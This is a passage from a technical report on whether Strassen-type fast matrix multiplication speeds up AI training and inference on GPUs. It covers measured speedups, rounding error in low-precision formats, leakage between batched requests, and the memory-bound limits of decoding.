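| Huang and colleagues | V100, 32-bit | cuBLAS | Strassen, two rounds | 19% at n = 20,480 |
| Zhu and colleagues | A100, 32-bit | cuBLAS | best of many or classical | 11.8% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | H20, 16-bit | cuBLAS | best of many or classical | 7.5% on average |
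| Zhu and colleagues | H20, 8-bit | CUTLASS | best of many or classical | 7.6% on average |
| Jangda | A100 and H200, 32-bit and 16-bit | cuBLAS and CUTLASS | Strassen-type, one round | up to 12% |
| Jangda | A100 and H200, 32-bit and 16-bit | cuBLAS and CUTLASS | Strassen-type, two rounds | up to 22% |

Jangda reports that matrix products ran up to 16% faster in the language models Phi-4 14B, Qwen-3 32B and LLaMA-3 405B. Zhu and colleagues replaced the matrix products in the three models they tested and timed the stage in which a model processes its whole input at once. With the weights combined in advance, this stage ran on average 12.2% faster in 16-bit and 11.5% faster in 8-bit on the H20, and 18.1% faster in 32-bit on the A100.

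Strassen-type algorithms now make some AI workloads faster on GPUs, but it is less clear how much of this gain would carry over to the chips that run the largest models. An H100 computes a 16-bit product by the classical method up to 6.7 times as fast as an H20, so Strassen's additions are much slower relative to the multiplications on an H100. Few developers still use 32-bit numbers for large products in language models, so the A100 results matter less than their size suggests. Jangda's H200 tests are closer to current practice, but the gains are the best cases across two chips and two formats, and typical 16-bit gains on the H200 may be much smaller. None of these measurements is from a Blackwell or Rubin GPU.

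Some of the gain also comes from sources other than saving multiplications. In a separate test on square 16-bit matrices, Zhu and colleagues used only one round of Strassen's method and beat cuBLAS by 3.1% to 17.1%. Saving multiplications in one round can account for at most a 14.3% gain, so part of the 17.1% must come from cuBLAS running below its potential at that size. In 8-bit, FalconGEMM converts the inputs to 8-bit numbers in the same pass that forms the sums, a技 technique that a classical kernel could also use. This change alone improved performance by up to 46% when there were few tokens.

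The kernels also needed careful tuning in the test on square matrices. At n = 4,096, one round produces 1,792 product tiles of 128 by 128 entries, which the H20's 78 processors could finish in 23 passes. Keeping the seven tiles for each part of the result on one processor avoids writing them to memory, but it leaves some processors idle at the end and takes 28 passes. Zhu and colleagues removed the idle time by letting two processors share a group of seven. But the processors were then reading from distant parts of memory, the cache worked poorly, and the chip hit its power limit and lowered its clock from 1.80 to 1.61 gigahertz. They had to reorder the tiles once more before the method was reliably faster. These changes raised the average gain from 5.3% for the straightforward version to 7.8%.

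### Why 48 products may be no faster than 49

In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Two rounds of Strassen's method take 49, and nobody had improved on that for complex numbers since 1969.

The original identity was no use for AI, where matrices contain real numbers, because its coefficients include the imaginary unit. Even real inputs become complex before the multiplications, and each complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. The identity's 48 products therefore take at least 144 real multiplications, while the classical method takes 64. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this obstacle in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* by rewriting the identity in different coordinates, which makes all its coefficients rational and keeps the number of products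 at 48.

The new method lowers the exponent from Strassen's 2.807 to 2.7925, but it takes about 10.84n^2.7925 operations, while Strassen's original takes about 7n^2.807. If both methods keep splitting the matrices down to single numbers, the new one needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 6 trillion rows.

A GPU would apply the identity once, to a 4-by-4 grid of blocks. The constant 10.84 implies that this takes 315 block operations, counting additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Two rounds of Strassen's method take 198 additions of blocks that size. (The outer round has 18 additions of blocks four times as large, which count as 72, and the seven inner rounds have 18 each.) The new identity therefore saves one block product but adds 117 block operations. If each block operation goes through main memory, the new identity breaks even with two rounds of Strassen's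 method on an H100 at n = 414,000. A single matrix of that size would take up more than 340 gigabytes, and the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

A kernel that groups its additions, as FalconGEMM does, would avoid most of this traffic. Such a kernel reads each input once and writes one combination per product, however many additions go into each combination. But even then, the new identity could beat two rounds of Strassen's method by a factor of at most 49/48, or about 2%, and the ordinary circuits would still have to do the extra additions.

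Dumas and colleagues also reduced the constant from 10.84 to 7 with an alternative basis. The program converts both matrices to a form in which the block combinations are simpler, multiplies them in that form, and converts the result back. This helps over many rounds, because the conversions are a negligible share of the work for large matrices. With a single round, the simpler combinations save little work to offset the conversions.

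The number of products predicts speed even less well when many identities share it. For 4-by-4 matrices, Fawzi and colleagues found more than 14,000 essentially different identities with 49 products. These differ, for example, in how many of their coefficients are zero, which affects how many blocks a kernel has to add.

The theorem of November 2026 doesn't help with the choice. For a 4-by-4 grid, it rules out identities with fewer than 23 products. AlphaEvolve's identity uses 48, so a much better one might exist, but the theorem gives no way to find it. AlphaEvolve has also sped up Google's classical kernels by tuning them, without using the 48-product identity.

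### Is it worth the trouble?

Weinstein (2026), in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?*, starts from the puzzle that fast matrix multiplication transformed theoretical computer science but still does not easily beat conventional algorithms in everyday computation. The measurements above only partly resolve this puzzle.

Those who think Strassen-type algorithms can become practical on GPUs have some good arguments. Tuned classical kernels already run close to the hardware's peak speed, while a Strassen-type algorithm's effective speed can exceed it. AI companies spend so much on matrix products that a 10% saving would pay for a lot of engineering. Newer hardware also favors these algorithms more, at least in 16-bit, where the matrix sizes at which they break even fall from the H100 to the B200 and again to Rubin.

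The algorithms are also getting better. Oded Schwartz, who with Eyal Zwecher published the identity for a 44-by-44 grid, has worked for years on overhead that operation counts leave out. In 2017 Elaye Karstadt and Schwartz used an alternative basis to reduce the additions in each round of Strassen's method from Winograd's 15 to 12, not counting the conversions to and from that basis. Later papers from Schwartz's group deal with memory use and accuracy. This work helps most when a program runs several rounds, as it can on processors whose arithmetic is slower relative to their memory. In FalconGEMM's tests on ordinary computer processors, all in 32-bit, the average gains over the best classical libraries were 12% to 18%.

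*Changing Base Without Losing Pace* (2025) replaces matrix products in neural networks with an operation that takes less computation and is modelled on Strassen's algorithm. The operation combines the inputs, multiplies the combinations and combines the results, but doesn't apply these steps recursively within the blocks. Its output is not the exact matrix product, so the lower bound of 9/4 doesn't apply to it.

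Chip designers could also build Strassen's method into the hardware, as *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* proposes. The paper reports that in seven earlier programs for CPUs and GPUs, Strassen's method became faster than classical multiplication only at matrix sizes between 896 and 20,000, which is too large for much of deep learning. A dedicated chip could put adders next to the multipliers, so that the sums never travel to memory. It would need seven grids of multipliers instead of the classical eight, and small matrix products would benefit too.

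The saving is again limited to an eighth of the multipliers per round, and in small number formats that saving may disappear. The sum of two 8-bit whole numbers can need nine bits, and a multiplier's area grows roughly with the product of its two input widths, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 64 units of area. Three of Strassen's seven products have sums for both inputs and four have a sum for one input, so the seven multipliers need 3 × 81 + 4 × 72 = 531 units, compared with 512 for the eight classical ones. With 16-bit whole numbers, the seven are about 5% smaller than the eight, before counting the adders. Floating-point formats avoid the extra bit by rounding the sum, which makes the result less accurate.

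For a company that buys its chips, the main argument against Strassen's method is that other changes gain more. Moving a matrix product from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles the peak speed on an H100 and more than quadruples it on a Rubin GPU. One round of Strassen's method gains at most 14%, and it makes the move to smaller formats harder. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*, predict that in 8-bit, every identity with seven products for 2-by-2 matrices has at least 5/3 times the typical rounding error of the classical method. Models with many small experts also have fewer products large enough to benefit. In 8-bit on the H20, FalconGEMM chose a Strassen-type algorithm for 98% of the layers it handled in HunyuanVideo, but only 58% in DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3. In training, the weights change after every step, so a program can't combine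 them just once.

Strassen-type algorithms also take work to maintain. Zhu and colleagues estimate that about 100 known identities, ten kinds of hardware, five number formats and 1,000 tuning options combine into millions of possible implementations, so they generate the code automatically.

The standard libraries haven't adopted Strassen-type algorithms by default. Jangda notes that cuBLAS and CUTLASS are optimised versions of the classical triple loop. Zhu and colleagues likewise treat Intel's MKL, Arm's Compute Library and the open-source OpenBLAS as standard multiplication, and describe Strassen-type algorithms as absent from deep learning in production. A contributor to *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, gives three practical reasons why no widely used library of this kind adopted Strassen's method: it needs extra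 storage, it is less effective for tall and wide matrices, and its accuracy guarantees are weaker. FalconGEMM and SubCuber have made progress on the first two. A general-purpose library can't easily ignore the third, because the programs that call it can't detect the loss of accuracy.

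## Whether the answers stay accurate in 16, 8 and 4 bits

A chip stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off whatever doesn't fit. The classical method multiplies the entries of the two matrices as they are. A Strassen-type algorithm first adds and subtracts blocks of each matrix, and the results often need more digits than the original entries, so the chip must round them before multiplying.

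A small example in FP8, the usual 8-bit format in AI, shows the effect. Its E4M3 version has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits after the leading 1. It can represent 64 and 72, but nothing in between. Suppose the first matrix has the rows (64, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the product equals the first matrix. Strassen's first product, m1 = (a + d)(e + h), includes the sum 64 + 1 = 65, which FP8 rounds to 64, so m1 becomes 128 instead of 130.

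Even if the chip makes no other error, the top left entry of the answer is now 128 − 1 − 64 − 1 = 62 instead of 64, and the bottom right entry is 128 − 1 − 64 − 64 = −1 instead of 1. Both are off by 2, which is 3% of the larger entry but enough to give the smaller one the wrong sign. The classical method computes all four entries exactly.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Let u be the largest relative error the chip can make in one rounding. As *Communication-Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Strassen's Matrix Multiplication* (2012) sets out, the classical method has a separate bound for each entry of the answer:

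error in entry (i, j) ≤ n · u · (|A_i1| · |B_1j| + … + |A_in| · |B_nj|).

Only row i of the first matrix and column j of the second appear in it, so small inputs guarantee a small error. Strassen-type algorithms have a single bound for all entries, which depends on the largest numbers anywhere in the two matrices:

error in any entry ≤ f(n) · u · max|A| · max|B|.

Ballard, Benson and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication*, worked out how this bound grows with each round. If K is the shared dimension, L rounds of Strassen's method followed by classical products give

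f = (K/2^L + 8L) · (K/2^L) · 12^L.

The 12 comes from the top left entry of the answer. Its four products expand to 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12 terms, ten of which have to cancel. For K = 8,192, one round makes the bound 3 times as large as with no rounds, two rounds make it 9 times as large, and three rounds 28 times. Repeating the method down to single numbers makes it about 170 million times as large.

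These are worst cases, and typical errors grow much more slowly. But better engineering can't restore the classical guarantee, which bounds the error in each entry separately. Ballard and colleagues point out that any algorithm with this kind of bound needs at least n³ operations. That rules out every 9/4 algorithm and even a single round of Strassen's method.

### The formats, and the trouble with shared scales

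The table compares the main formats. The rounding errors apply to numbers that aren't too close to zero for the format.

| Format | Bits per number | Digits after the leading 1 | Largest rounding error | A 1 disappears when added to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.4% | 256 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8, plus scales | 3 | 6% | 16 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 1 | 20% | 4 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 1 | 20% | 4 |

A 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, the chip multiplies each group of neighbouring numbers by a shared scale. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share a scale that is a power of two, according to *CertiSum* (2026). In NVFP4, 16 numbers share an FP8 scale and the whole matrix has another scale in 32 bits, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). The group scales account for the extra half bit per number that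 *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* (2026) counts for NVFP4.

Shared scales make it harder to add blocks. Suppose one MXFP4 group has scale 1 and contains a 3, and the matching group in another block has scale 8 and contains a 4, which stands for 32. Because the scales differ, the chip has to convert both numbers to a wider format, add them to get 35, choose a scale for the new group and round again. If the new scale is 8, then 35/8 = 4.375 rounds to 4, which stands for 32, so the rounded sum loses the 3.

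A program could keep the sums in 8 bits instead, but then it would have to multiply them in 8 bits. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones, while one round of Strassen's method gains at most 14%.

Chip designers could build the conversion into the hardware, but it would take up chip area. *MFSA* (2026), a design for a grid of multipliers, applies power-of-two scales exactly by adding exponents. Supporting NVFP4's fractional scales as well increases the grid's area by 11.8%, even with a method designed to keep the increase small. That figure is for ordinary matrix products. For Strassen's method, the circuit that adds blocks would also have to handle fractional scales, and one round of the method saves only 12.5% of the multipliers.

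Models also have little room for extra error in 4 bits. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4. It scored 62.58% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in FP8. But training failed when every linear layer used 4 bits, so NVIDIA kept 16% of these layers in BF16.

### Typical errors, and a better basis

For 8-bit products, Xie and colleagues estimate the typical error by counting blocks. For random matrices, each block product adds squared error in proportion to the number of blocks in its first factor, times the number in its second, times the number of output blocks that use it. This is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for Strassen's m1 and 4 for each of the other six products, for a total of 32. The classical method's eight products contribute 1 each, for a total of 8. Strassen's squared error is therefore four times as large,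 so its typical error is twice as large. The typical error doubles again with each further round.

This matters less in BF16. By the same count, rounding the sums in one round of Strassen's method adds an error of about 0.4% of a typical output entry. That is two to three times the error that already comes from rounding the finished product to BF16. Most models can probably tolerate the added error.

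A change of basis lowers the error without adding block products. It replaces the matrices A and B with XAY⁻¹ and YBZ⁻¹, where X, Y and Z are fixed matrices that mix the blocks, and converts the result back. Merging these steps into Strassen's formulas gives seven new products with different coefficients. The best choice of X, Y and Z reduces the estimated error from 2 times the classical error to the minimum of 5/3 times.

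Xie and colleagues tested this basis on 2,352 matrix products from five language models. It had a lower error than Strassen's original formulas in 98% of them, typically by about 15%. They then ran two models of about 70 billion parameters with one round of each method and measured the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token. In Qwen2.5-72B, Strassen's original formulas raised the loss by 0.108 over the unrounded model, and this basis raised it by 0.049. In Llama-3.3-70B, the increases were 0.135 and 0.122, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. On the H100 and H200, the new method was 10% to 21% slower than classical FP8.

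### What happens to a model's answers

The same group also tested whether the errors change a model's answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with fast FP8 products in every linear layer except the last. The table shows the model's accuracy on 240 questions from each of two multiple-choice science tests. The "repaired" versions multiply each token's row by a power of two before adding rows, so that the rows have similar sizes. They also choose the rounding of the weight sums to reduce the output error. The last column shows how often the model's answer on OpenBookQA changed when the only difference was in text it should not have been able to see.

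| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | Answers changed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, classical | 34.6% | 84.2% | 0% |
| FP8, classical | 33.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| FP8, two rounds of Strassen | 18.8% | 39.6% | 37.9% |
| FP8, one round, repaired | 35.4% | 82.5% | 7.1% |
| FP8, two rounds in a better basis, repaired | 32.9% | 80.8% | 7.9% |
| FalconGEMM, products combined separately | 31.7% | 80.0% | 7.5% |
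| FalconGEMM, products combined in the kernel | 32.9% | 78.3% | 4.6% |

Two rounds without the repairs ruin the model's accuracy, but with the repairs, or with only one round, it comes close to the classical level. The tests had so few questions that differences of two or three points could be chance, although FalconGEMM scored below classical FP8 on both.

The last column points to a problem that accuracy scores don't detect. A language model should predict each token only from the text before it. In a linear layer, each row of the input matrix belongs to one token, and Strassen's method adds rows of different tokens. In exact arithmetic the other tokens' contributions cancel, but after rounding some of them can remain, so a later token can affect an earlier token's output. In the small example above, if the two rows belong to two tokens, the first token's output is 62, but it would be 64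 if the second token's row were all zeros.

Servers process many requests together, so the rows may belong to different users. With FalconGEMM, changing only the second request in a batch changed the answer to the first on 40% to 44% of 164 factual questions. In another test, the probabilities of the first request's five most likely next tokens were enough to identify which of 32 texts the second request contained in at least 99.4% of cases. A company serving many customers would be unlikely to accept these effects for a speed gain of a few percent.

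Algorithms with the same error under the counting estimate can also differ greatly in accuracy. Flipping the signs of whole rows or columns of blocks gives 512 versions of two-round Strassen, which all have the same estimated error and compute the same product in exact arithmetic. Across these versions, the model's perplexity (another measure of how badly it predicts text) in FP8 ranged from 1.4 to 1,056 times its BF16 value. With Strassen's original signs, it was 63 times the BF16 value.

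### Remedies that work, and what they cost

Rescaling is the oldest remedy, and it is exact when the factors are powers of two. Scaling the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second gives each output entry an error bound that depends only on the largest numbers in the row and column used to compute it. A program can also keep the products in high precision until it has combined them. Zhu and colleagues say this is why FalconGEMM's errors are about 17% lower than those of AlphaTensor's implementation.

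In 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, fast methods can be more accurate than the classical one. *Fast matrix multiplication* (Sidebottom, 2026) combined identities in accurate bases on an Apple M4 Pro processor. For random matrices with entries of similar size, the results had 0.38 to 0.61 times the error of Apple's routine, and the programs ran 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. One reason for the lower error is that smaller blocks have shorter sums, so fewer rounding errors build up. This advantage mostly disappears on tensor cores with 8-bit inputs, because they already add in higher precision and the main error comes from rounding the inputs. Sidebottom also found that badly scaled matrices needed rescaling, which took up to 4% of the time, and that the method failed on one pattern of large and small entries even after rescaling.

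Information can leak between tokens unless the cancellation is exact. Xie and colleagues make it exact by using 8-bit whole numbers between −127 and 127. If every entry is between −63 and 63, the sum of two entries still fits in 8 bits, and one round of Strassen's method gives exactly the same result as the classical method on the same entries. Two rounds add up to four entries at a time, so the limit falls to 31. Each round therefore reduces the precision of each entry by about one bit.

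With the limit of 31, three of four models predicted text worse than with classical FP8. With the limit of 63 and two standard techniques for reducing rounding error, all four predicted text at least as well as with FP8, and a server with H20 GPUs processed 1.2% to 5.6% more tokens per second. This is the best evidence that a fast method can stay accurate in 8 bits, but the limit of 63 allows only one round. There is hardly any room in 4 bits, where whole numbers would run from −7 to 7 and the same rule would limit the entries to 3 for one round and to 1 for two.

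### What the 9/4 construction would demand

A low exponent doesn't by itself make an algorithm inaccurate. *Fast matrix multiplication is stable* proves error bounds of the weaker kind for a wide class of algorithms that divide matrices into blocks. *Computational Complexity and Numerical Stability of Linear Problems* (2009) shows that for every exponent above ω, some algorithm with that exponent has such a bound. So there are numerically stable algorithms with exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes, but the factor f(n) in their bounds may be enormous, like the constant in their operation counts.

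Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* avoids rounding by using whole numbers of any length. If the inputs have B bits, every intermediate number has O(B + log n) bits, but the notation again leaves out a large constant. One step of the construction takes polynomials fixed by their values at w whole-number points and evaluates them at 2w − 1 such points. The largest coefficients in this step grow roughly as 8^w. With Pass's formula and c = 4, an algorithm needs a w of about 10^56 to beat the classical method, so the largest coefficients would each have on the order of 10^56 digits.

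The parameter ε causes a separate difficulty. Strassen's small approximate recipe computes x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ as

((x₀ + εx₁)(y₀ + εy₁) − x₀y₀) / ε,

which becomes more exact as ε shrinks. Let all four inputs be 1, so the right answer is 2. In FP8, ε = 1/8 gives 2.125. With ε = 1/16, the chip rounds 1.0625 to 1, and the answer is 0. BF16 gets as close as 2.008, with ε = 1/128, and also returns 0 at the next step, 1/256. Nested recipes divide by higher powers of ε, which magnifies the rounding errors further. After a division by ε^10, even 32-bit arithmetic would leave an error of roughly 20% or more.

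The interpolation that removes ε also magnifies rounding errors. If it uses ε = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it adds the results with large weights of alternating sign, and each weight multiplies the rounding error in its result. The largest weight is 252 for ten values of ε and about 10^29 for a hundred. Better-chosen values would keep the weights smaller, but they wouldn't shorten the coefficients from the other step.

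A chip would therefore need exact arithmetic on very long numbers, but tensor cores handle only short ones. A program can cut each long number into 8-bit pieces and multiply every piece of one number by every piece of the other. For 240-bit numbers, that takes 30 × 30 = 900 small multiplications in place of one. At n = 8,192, this 900-fold increase is larger than the 861-fold saving that a 9/4 algorithm would bring if its constant were 1.

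## From a faster product to a faster training run or answer

Suppose a fast algorithm makes large matrix products 10% faster on current chips without spoiling the answers. What the whole job gains depends on how much of its time those products take. If their share is f and they become s times as fast, the rest of the job still takes 1 − f of the old time, and the products now take f/s. The whole job becomes

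1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that run only partly in parallel.

Suppose matrix products take 60% of the time, so f = 0.6. If they become 10% faster, the job takes 0.4 + 0.6/1.1 = 0.945 of the old time, which makes it about 6% faster. If they become ten times as fast, the job becomes 2.2 times as fast, and if they take no time at all, it becomes 2.5 times as fast. A 9/4 algorithm would bring an 861-fold saving at n = 8,192 if its constant were 1, which would make the job just under 2.5 times as fast.

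Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, which is often too optimistic. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) gives an example from training a language model. AMD's MI300A chip has twice the peak speed with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and large matrix products keep nearly all of that advantage. With f = 0.6, the law predicts a training step 1.43 times as fast. The measured step was 1.15 times as fast, partly because converting numbers to 8 bits adds work. The 8-bit step launched 1.65 times as many kernels as the 16-bit step.

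### Where a training step spends its time

A training step consists of a forward pass that makes the model's predictions, a backward pass that works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and an update of the weights. Almost all of the arithmetic is in matrix products, but much of the time goes elsewhere. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov et al., 2021) reported that matrix products made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time in training the language model BERT on a V100 GPU.

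Recent measurements of the share of time spent on matrix products are similar for dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Chopper*, traced every kernel while training Meta's Llama 3 8B on eight AMD MI300X GPUs. Matrix products took about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives about 70% for the much larger Llama 3 405B, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, which divides its work among 256 experts per layer. Choosing experts and sorting the tokens for them adds about 9% to the time of a layer, even after optimisation, and the many small products use the GPU less efficiently.

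These shares leave out the products inside attention, which specialised kernels compute together with other steps. Attention's share grows with the length of the text, because each token is compared with more others. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) varied the sequence length for an internal NVIDIA model with 2 trillion parameters, keeping each step at about 4 million tokens. As sequences grew from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, standard attention rose from 3% to 64% of all GPU activity, and the time per step rose from 5.1 to 35.8 seconds. The time for the other matrix products changed by less than 5%. If those products took half of the step at 8,000 tokens, they would take about 7% at 1 million, and removing them would make the step only 8% faster.

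Attention can take longer than the matrix products for other reasons too. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Sparse attention took about a quarter of kernel time, excluding communication, which was more than the dense and expert products combined. The kernels for this new kind of attention were a known bottleneck there, so better ones would raise the matrix products' share of the time.

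Large models also need many GPUs, which have to exchange weights and results and wait for one another. According to *Hummingbird* (2026), idle gaps caused by communication and synchronisation typically take more than 20% or even 30% of GPU time in the workloads it examined, and smaller gaps can take another 10% to 20%. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, sending tokens to experts on other machines can take up to 60% of training time before optimisation.

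Engineers often divide a model by giving each group of GPUs some of its layers, so the groups work like stations on an assembly line. Fan and colleagues timed this with a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last group had 20% more computing to do than the average group, and GPUs in the first group spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting. With perfectly balanced groups, the idle time would have been 4.5%. Faster matrix multiplication would shorten every group's work but wouldn't remove the imbalance.

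### The share of peak speed in large runs

Dividing the arithmetic that a model needs by what the chips could have done in the same time also shows how much time goes elsewhere. Fan and colleagues trained their 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300 GPUs, a Blackwell type. Each GPU did 1,060 trillion useful operations per second. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion for each GPU in a 72-GPU rack, so the run reached 42% of that peak. But the run did most of its products in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so it reached about 21% of what the tensor cores could do.

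Other large runs are in the same range. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues' *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports 858 trillion operations per second per GPU with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 B300s. That is 38% of the 16-bit peak and 19% of the 8-bit peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of the B300's 16-bit peak for steady training, and 18% when it includes the slow periods after restarts, a loss that no kernel can recover.

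A single large product in 8 bits reaches about two thirds of peak speed. If the products in Fan and colleagues' run reached that speed too, the useful ones took about a third of the time (21% divided by 65%). Products probably took a somewhat larger share in total, because small ones are less efficient and programs often compute some results twice to save memory. Counts of useful work leave out these repeats, but a faster algorithm would speed them up too.

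Low clock speed also keeps runs below the peak. On the MI300X, Kurzynski and colleagues found that it was the largest reason, ahead of poor use of the matrix circuits, communication and launch delays. By doing fewer multiplications, Strassen's method might also save power and let the clock rise. But power use could instead increase, as in the H20 test, where scattered memory accesses pushed the chip to its power limit.

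### Transfers that run behind the products

Amdahl's law treats a job as parts that run one after another. In a training run, GPUs often fetch the weights for the next product while they compute the current one, so part of the communication takes no extra time. A faster product may finish before the transfer does, and then the GPU has to wait.

Fan and colleagues give a formula for this. Let an expert's weights be split among r GPUs, so that each GPU has to collect the missing part before it can multiply. If the expert receives T tokens, each weight takes b bytes, the links carry L bytes per second and the product runs at F operations per second, then

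time for the product / time for the transfer = 2TL / (b(1 − 1/r)F).

The ratio of multiplication time to transfer time doesn't depend on the size of the weight matrix, since a larger matrix takes proportionally longer both to multiply and to send. With 8,192 tokens, one byte per weight, four GPUs, links of 100 gigabytes per second and multiplication at 2,000 trillion operations per second, the ratio is 1.09, so the multiplication lasts just long enough to cover the transfer. If the multiplication were 10% faster, it would finish first, and any further speedup would only make the GPUs wait longer for the transfer.

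The example is a bit pessimistic because Fan and colleagues start each transfer well ahead, so it can also overlap with attention and other work. Larger batches help as well. But Tao and colleagues found that running communication and computation at the same time can slow both by more than the overlap saves.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, so thousands of tokens go through each layer together. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes prefill as "compute-intensive" and decode as more constrained by memory bandwidth.

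The difference comes from how often the chip uses each weight after reading it. Suppose a server writes answers for B requests at once. For each weight, it does one multiplication and one addition per request, or 2B operations in total. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so the chip does B operations for every byte of weights it reads. A B200 needs about 250 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy, which means about 250 requests at once.

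The table shows this calculation for one weight matrix from DeepSeek-V3's ordinary feed-forward layers, 7,168 by 18,432. The matrix has 132 million weights and takes up 264 megabytes. The times assume a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and a peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second, and leave out the much smaller inputs and outputs.

| Requests served together | Time to read the weights (microseconds) | Time for the arithmetic (microseconds) |
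|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 33 | 4.2 |
| 128 | 33 | 17 |
| 250 | 33 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 132 |

The arithmetic and the memory transfers run at the same time, so the slower one determines how long the product takes. With 32 requests, an algorithm that needed half the multiplications would reduce the arithmetic from 4.2 to 2.1 microseconds, but the product would still take 33 microseconds. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues designed FalconGEMM to use the classical method when a product is memory-bound.

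Measurements fit the rule well. *PAPI* (2025) studied OPT-30B decoding on an A100, which needs about 160 operations per byte to be compute-bound. The server used speculative decoding, in which a method that takes less compute guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. With eight guesses per request, 16 requests put 128 tokens through each layer, and the weight products were still memory-bound. With 32 requests, or 256 tokens, they became compute-bound.

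Smaller number formats change the required number of requests less than one might expect, because the chip also multiplies smaller numbers faster. With B requests, a 4-bit weight supports 4B operations per byte. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives NVIDIA's GB200 a 4-bit peak of 10,000 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. That is 1,250 operations per byte, which requires about 313 requests. The figures that Shan and colleagues report for OpenAI's Jalapeño give about 220 requests.

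### Long contexts and small experts

Serving more requests together makes the weight products compute-bound, but not attention. Requests share the weights, but each has its own KV cache, which holds numbers about all its earlier tokens and is read again for each new token. In Llama 3 8B, four attention heads use each cached number, so attention does only four operations per byte it reads from a 16-bit cache, however many requests the server handles.

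The caches can be larger than the model. According to *LIMINAL* (2025), serving 32 users with Llama 3 405B takes 881 gigabytes if each has a context of 64,000 tokens, and 1.4 terabytes with 128,000. The difference is all cache. For the whole model at a batch of 32, *LIMINAL* calculates 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3, both far below what a B200 needs. DeepSeek-V3's figure is probably higher because all of its attention heads share one compressed cache.

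*Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) warns against assuming that decode has become compute-bound once the batch is so large that adding requests no longer raises the total speed. *SLIM* (2026) cites several studies that suggest the caches are the main bottleneck at large batch sizes. If so, a faster product would help little even at those sizes.

Models with many experts need much larger batches. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 receives one token in 32 on average, so a server has to handle 8,000 requests at once to give each expert 250 tokens. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) notes that the tokens don't spread evenly, and a layer can't finish until the GPU with the most tokens has finished. The same problem affects prefill, where even a prompt of 8,192 tokens leaves DeepSeek-V3's experts slightly below the B200's threshold unless the server processes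 several prompts together.

A large enough service can become compute-bound. *LatentMoE* considers Qwen3-235B, which has 128 experts and uses eight per token, with the experts spread over 64 GPUs. In 4 bits, each expert needs about 313 tokens to become compute-bound. That takes 5,000 requests, or 78 per GPU, which is plausible for a busy service. But the 4-bit format also leaves Strassen's method the least room for rounding errors.

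### Which products are wide enough

Even a compute-bound product may be too narrow for a Strassen-type algorithm to pay off. If the program combines the weights in advance, FalconGEMM's condition for one round of Strassen's method no longer involves the number of tokens. Its left side becomes

(1/4) / (2.75/N + 1/K),

where K and N are the lengths of the lists of numbers that go in and come out for each token. More tokens mean more multiplications saved, but also more input blocks to combine, and the two grow together. A larger batch therefore can't rescue a layer that is too narrow.

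On a B200, the left side has to exceed 500 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision. The table gives its value for five models. The first four have experts, whose sizes Fan and colleagues list. Each expert first expands or shrinks a token's list and then returns it to its original length, so each of these four models has two values.

| Model | Length of a token's list | Length inside the layer | Left side, going in | Left side, coming out |
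|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 2,688 | 1,856 | 135 | 160 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 2,048 | 169 | 287 |
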